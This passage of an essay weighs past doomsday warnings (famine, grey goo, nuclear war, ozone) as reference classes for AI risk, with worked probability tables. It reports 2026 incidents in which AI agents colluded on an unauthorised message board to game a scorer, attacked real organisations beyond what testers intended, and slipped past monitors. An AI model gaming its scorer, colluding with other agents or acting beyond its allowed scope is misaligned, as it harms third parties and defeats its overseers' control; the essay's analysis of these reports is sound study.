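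Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities AI would need to speed up its own development are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. METR, which published their work, tests AI systems independently of the companies that build them. The self-improvement argument predicts this rapid improvement, but it would be expected anyway because the industry is spending heavily on those abilities.

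Ehrlich's case for mass famine was sound except for one step, about harvests, but that error was enough to make his conclusion wrong. The AI argument is a little less fragile, because people could lose control gradually, without a sudden leap in intelligence. It still depends on its last step, though, and the evidence does not extend to that step.

### The incidents of 2026

Until recently, AI risk had no measured precursor. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The best outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had put the agents in separate test environments, but about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat. About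 700 joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes in a summary of the report that the reason the agents gave most often was to learn how the test was scored, so that they could trick the scorer. They worked hard to make their cheating look legitimate to the scorer, but rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

The investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and studied about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from one week. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how well the company's safeguards had worked. OpenAI later disclosed that agents had been using such message boards during training since May, before the week the investigators studied.

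Four of Anthropic's Claude models attacked real organisations during hacking exercises. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but an outside partner had mistakenly left the connection open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, kept reasoning that it was in a simulation despite strong signs that it was not. When Anthropic reran the episode from several points with clearer evidence that the environment was real, the model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In July the company had described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September it had concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it finish the task, and that the company should not have relied so heavily on the model's own account of its beliefs.

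How often this happens depends heavily on where people look. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found only those four incidents that severe. Anthropic acknowledges in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that, in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, the same Mythos 5 went beyond what the testers intended and affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The institute had asked the model to hack something and had deliberately given it internet access, with the usual safeguards switched off. Most of the 481 million transcripts did not involve such conditions. Neither figure is a rate for ordinary use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes much milder misconduct in ordinary work, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website or getting round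 a restriction on some data, which had minimal effects.

These incidents support the early steps of the argument well. The agents did things their makers did not want, on a large scale, and Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of anything so severe. One type of monitor it tested afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

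Anthropic also found no sign that its models had goals beyond the assigned task. This makes malice less of a concern, but it is only weak evidence against AI risk, because the argument for that risk doesn't assume that a machine has goals of its own. Omohundro's chess robot, for example, resists being switched off only because it is trying to win at chess.

The incidents are much weaker evidence about catastrophe. Nobody died, the agents were pursuing a higher score, and one Anthropic model stopped as soon as it identified its target as real, though it carried on in most reruns. Swine flu also had a real precursor in 1976, an outbreak among soldiers, but no epidemic followed.

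The precursors also differ in kind from those of the best-supported warnings. Lead, CFCs and carbon dioxide built up year after year and were hard to remove, whereas developers can at least partly train bad behaviour out of a model. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer ones did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic was cautious about this improvement because the newer models took the harmful action only after stating, correctly, that the test was a simulation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes a new system that blocks attempts to escape a test and alerts a person. However, AI capability does build up, and if it grows faster than misbehaviour shrinks, the harm per incident could rise while incidents become rarer.

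Someone who thinks AI is ordinary software with ordinary faults would also have expected trouble once companies gave it hacking tools and an internet connection. Suppose, using invented numbers, that incidents like these had a 90% chance of occurring by now if the warnings about losing control are right, and a 30% chance if they are wrong. The likelihood ratio would then be 3, which is useful evidence but far from proof.

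One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that might be the last. That forecast will be difficult to check, because a few years without another warning shot could mean either that developers had fixed the problem or that agents had become better at hiding it.

### Grey goo

The past warning most similar to those about AI has faded. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined molecule-sized machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. If each machine made a copy every 1,000 seconds, the number would double 36 times in ten hours.

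2³⁶ ≈ 69 billion

Drexler calculated that self-copying machines would outweigh the Earth within two days, if they did not run out of raw materials long before then. A machine that escaped and could feed on living things might turn the biosphere into copies of itself, a scenario that became known as grey goo. Like I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, it depends on a machine that makes more or better machines, so growth accelerates.

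Drexler's warning about nanotechnology found a wide audience in April 2000, when Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. Joy wanted scientists to give up some research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He was an insider in computing but an outsider to nanotechnology. Drexler was also the best-known promoter of nanotechnology, and AI companies now often promote the technology they warn about.

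Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, argued in 2001 that self-replicating molecular machines were impossible, because fingers that handled single atoms would be too thick for such a tiny space and would stick to what they held. Drexler replied that enzymes assemble molecules without fingers. Neither could produce an experiment to settle the question. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed nanotechnology for the government. They found no evidence that anyone could make such machines, and advised regulators to concentrate on ordinary nanoparticles that people might breathe in. The same year Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that factories using molecular machines would not need any that could survive on their own, so nobody would create grey goo by accident. Drexler told *Nature* that he wished he had never used the term.

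In 2004, AI risk had much the same standing as the warning about Drexler's replicator, because the argument for it was almost entirely an account of how the harm could happen. Since then, companies have built machines that write programs and pursue long tasks, while nobody has built even a crude replicator. Phoenix and Drexler could say that nobody had a reason to build the dangerous version, since a replicator that could survive on its own would have been useless to a factory. That isn't true of AI, because companies compete to sell agents that work for hours without supervision.

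A warning that rests only on a proposed mechanism can still be right. The physicist Leo Szilard conceived of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone had split a uranium atom, and began trying to keep the idea secret. A precursor appeared within six years, when he and others measured the extra neutrons that splitting uranium releases, which a chain reaction requires. Grey goo never reached that stage. The Hugging Face result is less decisive than the neutron measurement, because physicists understood the physics well enough to calculate what would come next, while no theory lets anyone calculate how an agent that cheats on a test will behave when it is far more capable.

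### The same cases on both sides

People who cite past warnings to argue against AI risk tend to choose similar examples. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls fear of AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. It cites both a 1964 magazine article announcing an age of famine and claims from the early 1970s that the Earth could not support four billion people. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) puts AI last in a series that includes nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming. Mueller adds American fears of Japan, China and international terrorism, which were mostly about foreign powers rather than technology.

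Some of the examples are inaccurate. R Street Institute's *Is AI doomsday another bust?* (2026) mentions the Mayan calendar and a forecast of apocalypse by 2023 that the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg "seemed" to make. Her 2018 post warned that climate change would wipe out humanity unless people stopped using fossil fuels within five years, so 2023 was the deadline for acting, not the predicted date of extinction.

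Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote a 2025 book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, answer this kind of list in *Aren’t people always panicking and overreacting to things?*, a page on the book's website. They agree that people often overreact. But some dangers are real, they write, and the only way to tell is to look at the details of each case. Their examples are nuclear war, the ozone layer, and the people who saw the danger in Germany in 1935 and left. (They say that the ozone layer recovered after the ban on CFCs, although the recovery is far from complete.)

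Both sides cite nuclear war and global warming. Mueller counts nuclear war as a failed prophecy because the Cold War ended peacefully. Yudkowsky and Soares, like Petillo in *Memetic Judo #1*, count it as a real danger that people averted. Palladium's version of global warming, a planet too hot for human life, has not happened. Petillo thinks moderate efforts have mostly averted the danger, although the world is still warming.

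| Case | As an argument against AI risk | As an argument for it | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overpopulation | A failed prophecy | Not really a doomsday prediction | False alarm on mass famine |
| Nuclear war | A failed prophecy | Real, and averted | Disputed, since nobody can rerun the Cold War |
| Global warming | A failed prophecy | Real, and mostly averted | The warming is real and continuing, and the extreme versions have not happened |
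| Ozone layer | Not on Mueller's list | Real, and averted | Vindicated, with the worst harm averted |

Mueller approves of a *New York Times* editorial arguing that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. This weakens his case a little, because if restraint is why the bombs did not fall, the peaceful outcome is a reason to act on such warnings.

Petillo goes too far in the other direction, concluding from four cases that people should assume by default that AI risk is real and that only an active global effort will prevent disaster. Cases in which experts backed the warning and governments acted can't establish that such an effort is necessary, because they don't show what would have happened if the warnings had been ignored. Yudkowsky and Soares's advice to examine each case is sound, but it doesn't help most people, who can't judge the technical argument and are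 the ones who turn to the record of past warnings.

### Does any past class fit?

Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, think the whole exercise is a mistake. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argued that an insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from many past crashes involving similar drivers, but that no comparable record exists for extinction by AI. People have used animal extinctions, industrial revolutions and deadly accidents as reference classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these can be used to predict whether people will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan take seriously the prospect of AI automating its own research, without assuming that this leads to superintelligence.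 They argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability, and that society's resilience is the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, by the economist Zach Freitas-Groff, collects dozens of possible reference classes. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a system that can do most of what people can.) His estimates of the chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combines the classes. The table gives the weighted average for three of his classes, each covering fifty years.

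| Class | What it counts | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Newly arrived intelligent species | How often other species died out, for example large animals after people reached a new continent | 6.7% |
| Threatening inventions | How often an invention that seemed able to end humanity did so | 3.9% |
| Known extinction threats | Estimates for asteroids, exploding stars, engineered disease and similar threats | 0.005% |

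Freitas-Groff's estimate for threatening inventions shows how such numbers arise. No invention has ended humanity, but a rate of exactly zero would be overconfident after so few trials. He used a standard correction, under which n inventions without an extinction give an estimate of

0.5 ÷ (n + 1)

His lowest figure, 0.61%, comes from a list of 81 inventions, and his highest, 6.3%, from about seven broad categories, so the estimate depends on how finely he divided the list. He concedes that the definition of a threatening invention is subjective and that the result depends heavily on the correction. Even the long list rules out little, because humanity would still have about a 1% chance of surviving all 81 inventions if each had a 5.5% chance of ending it.

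Critics call this kind of dispute "reference-class tennis" because each side can always answer with another class. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows what someone has to believe to reach a high or a low number. People who expect the worst rely on what humans did to other species. That is useful to know, but Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 is too wide to guide policy as a probability. Their objection also applies to Mueller, because if no class fits, a list of failed prophecies can't lower the probability, just as the ozone case can't raise it.

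Comparisons can still be useful for other purposes. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons, and found that many of the lessons do not require the two technologies to be alike. In 1946 the United States proposed handing dangerous nuclear work to an international body. Some historians think the Soviet Union refused because the plan looked like a way to preserve the American lead. Anyone drafting an AI treaty can learn from that without believing AI is like a bomb.

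**Nobody could record an extinction warning that came true.** Because only survivors can keep the record, the 81 harmless inventions may be even weaker evidence than the arithmetic suggests. But this objection applies only to claims of total extinction. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would have left billions of people to record it, so survivors can fairly count forecasts of disasters on that scale. Those forecasts, including Morgenthau's nuclear war and Ehrlich's worst famines, have not come true either. The objection also gives no support to AI risk, since an uninformative record is not evidence for or against it.

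**Most past warnings concerned limited harms.** Of the eight cases, only the collider scare was about the end of humanity from the start, and it was a false alarm. Several of the others combined a sober main claim with an extreme one, and the extreme one usually proved wrong. The year 2000 fault was real but society did not collapse, and DDT killed birds but the countryside did not fall silent. A sceptic can fairly say that AI risk looks the same, with misbehaving agents as the sober claim and extinction as the extreme one.

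Some of those extreme claims failed partly because people acted on the sober ones. Scientists have also underestimated harm. The ozone hole was worse than any forecast, and Patterson underestimated how far people's lead levels exceeded the natural level. *Memetic Judo #1* adds an argument from the AI safety campaigner Connor Leahy, who points out that the most damage a technology can do has grown from the sword to the nuclear arsenal. If that continues, warnings about older technologies will understate what new ones can do. The trend is real, but it only shows how much damage is possible. Nuclear weapons have been able to kill hundreds of millions of people for more than sixty years and have not done so.

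### How much the choice of class decides

Two people who agree on the evidence can still reach different estimates of AI risk if they start from different classes of past cases. For example, one might start from Mazur's health warnings, of which 18 in 31 proved true, and the other from Freitas-Groff's list of 81 threatening inventions, with its rate of 0.61%. If both give the 2026 incidents a likelihood ratio of 3, a figure invented for this example, each multiplies their starting odds by 3.

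- Health warnings: 18 to 13 becomes 54 to 13, a probability of 54 ÷ 67 ≈ 81%.
- Threatening inventions: 0.61 to 99.39 becomes 1.83 to 99.39, a probability of 1.83 ÷ 101.22 ≈ 1.8%.

The next table adds two more starting points and a stronger likelihood ratio of 10, also invented.

| Starting class | Before the evidence | Ratio of 3 | Ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazur's health warnings | 58% | 81% | 93% |
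| Threatening inventions, in seven categories | 6.3% | 17% | 40% |
| Threatening inventions, 81 counted singly | 0.61% | 1.8% | 5.8% |
| Known extinction threats | 0.0054% | 0.016% | 0.054% |

Making the evidence more than three times as strong raises the estimate of a person who counts 81 inventions from 1.8% to 5.8%. Switching to Mazur's class raises it to 81%. Reaching 81% by evidence alone would take a likelihood ratio of about 680, and no feature of the eight cases comes close to that. Two people can therefore agree about everything that happened in 2026 and still disagree almost completely about AI risk, because they chose different reference classes before looking at the evidence.

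The two percentages differ partly because they measure different things. Mazur counted a warning as true if the hazard was real, even if it harmed only some people. Freitas-Groff's figure is for extinction. Someone could consistently think that AI warnings are probably right about some serious harm and that, if they are, the chance of extinction is about 1 in 45.

Giving both classes the same likelihood ratio is also a simplification. If most of the 81 inventions never produced a measured precursor, then a precursor is rarer among harmless inventions than among Mazur's false alarms and should count for more, which would close some of the gap. To work out how much, someone would have to go through the list and record what people had measured about each invention at the time.
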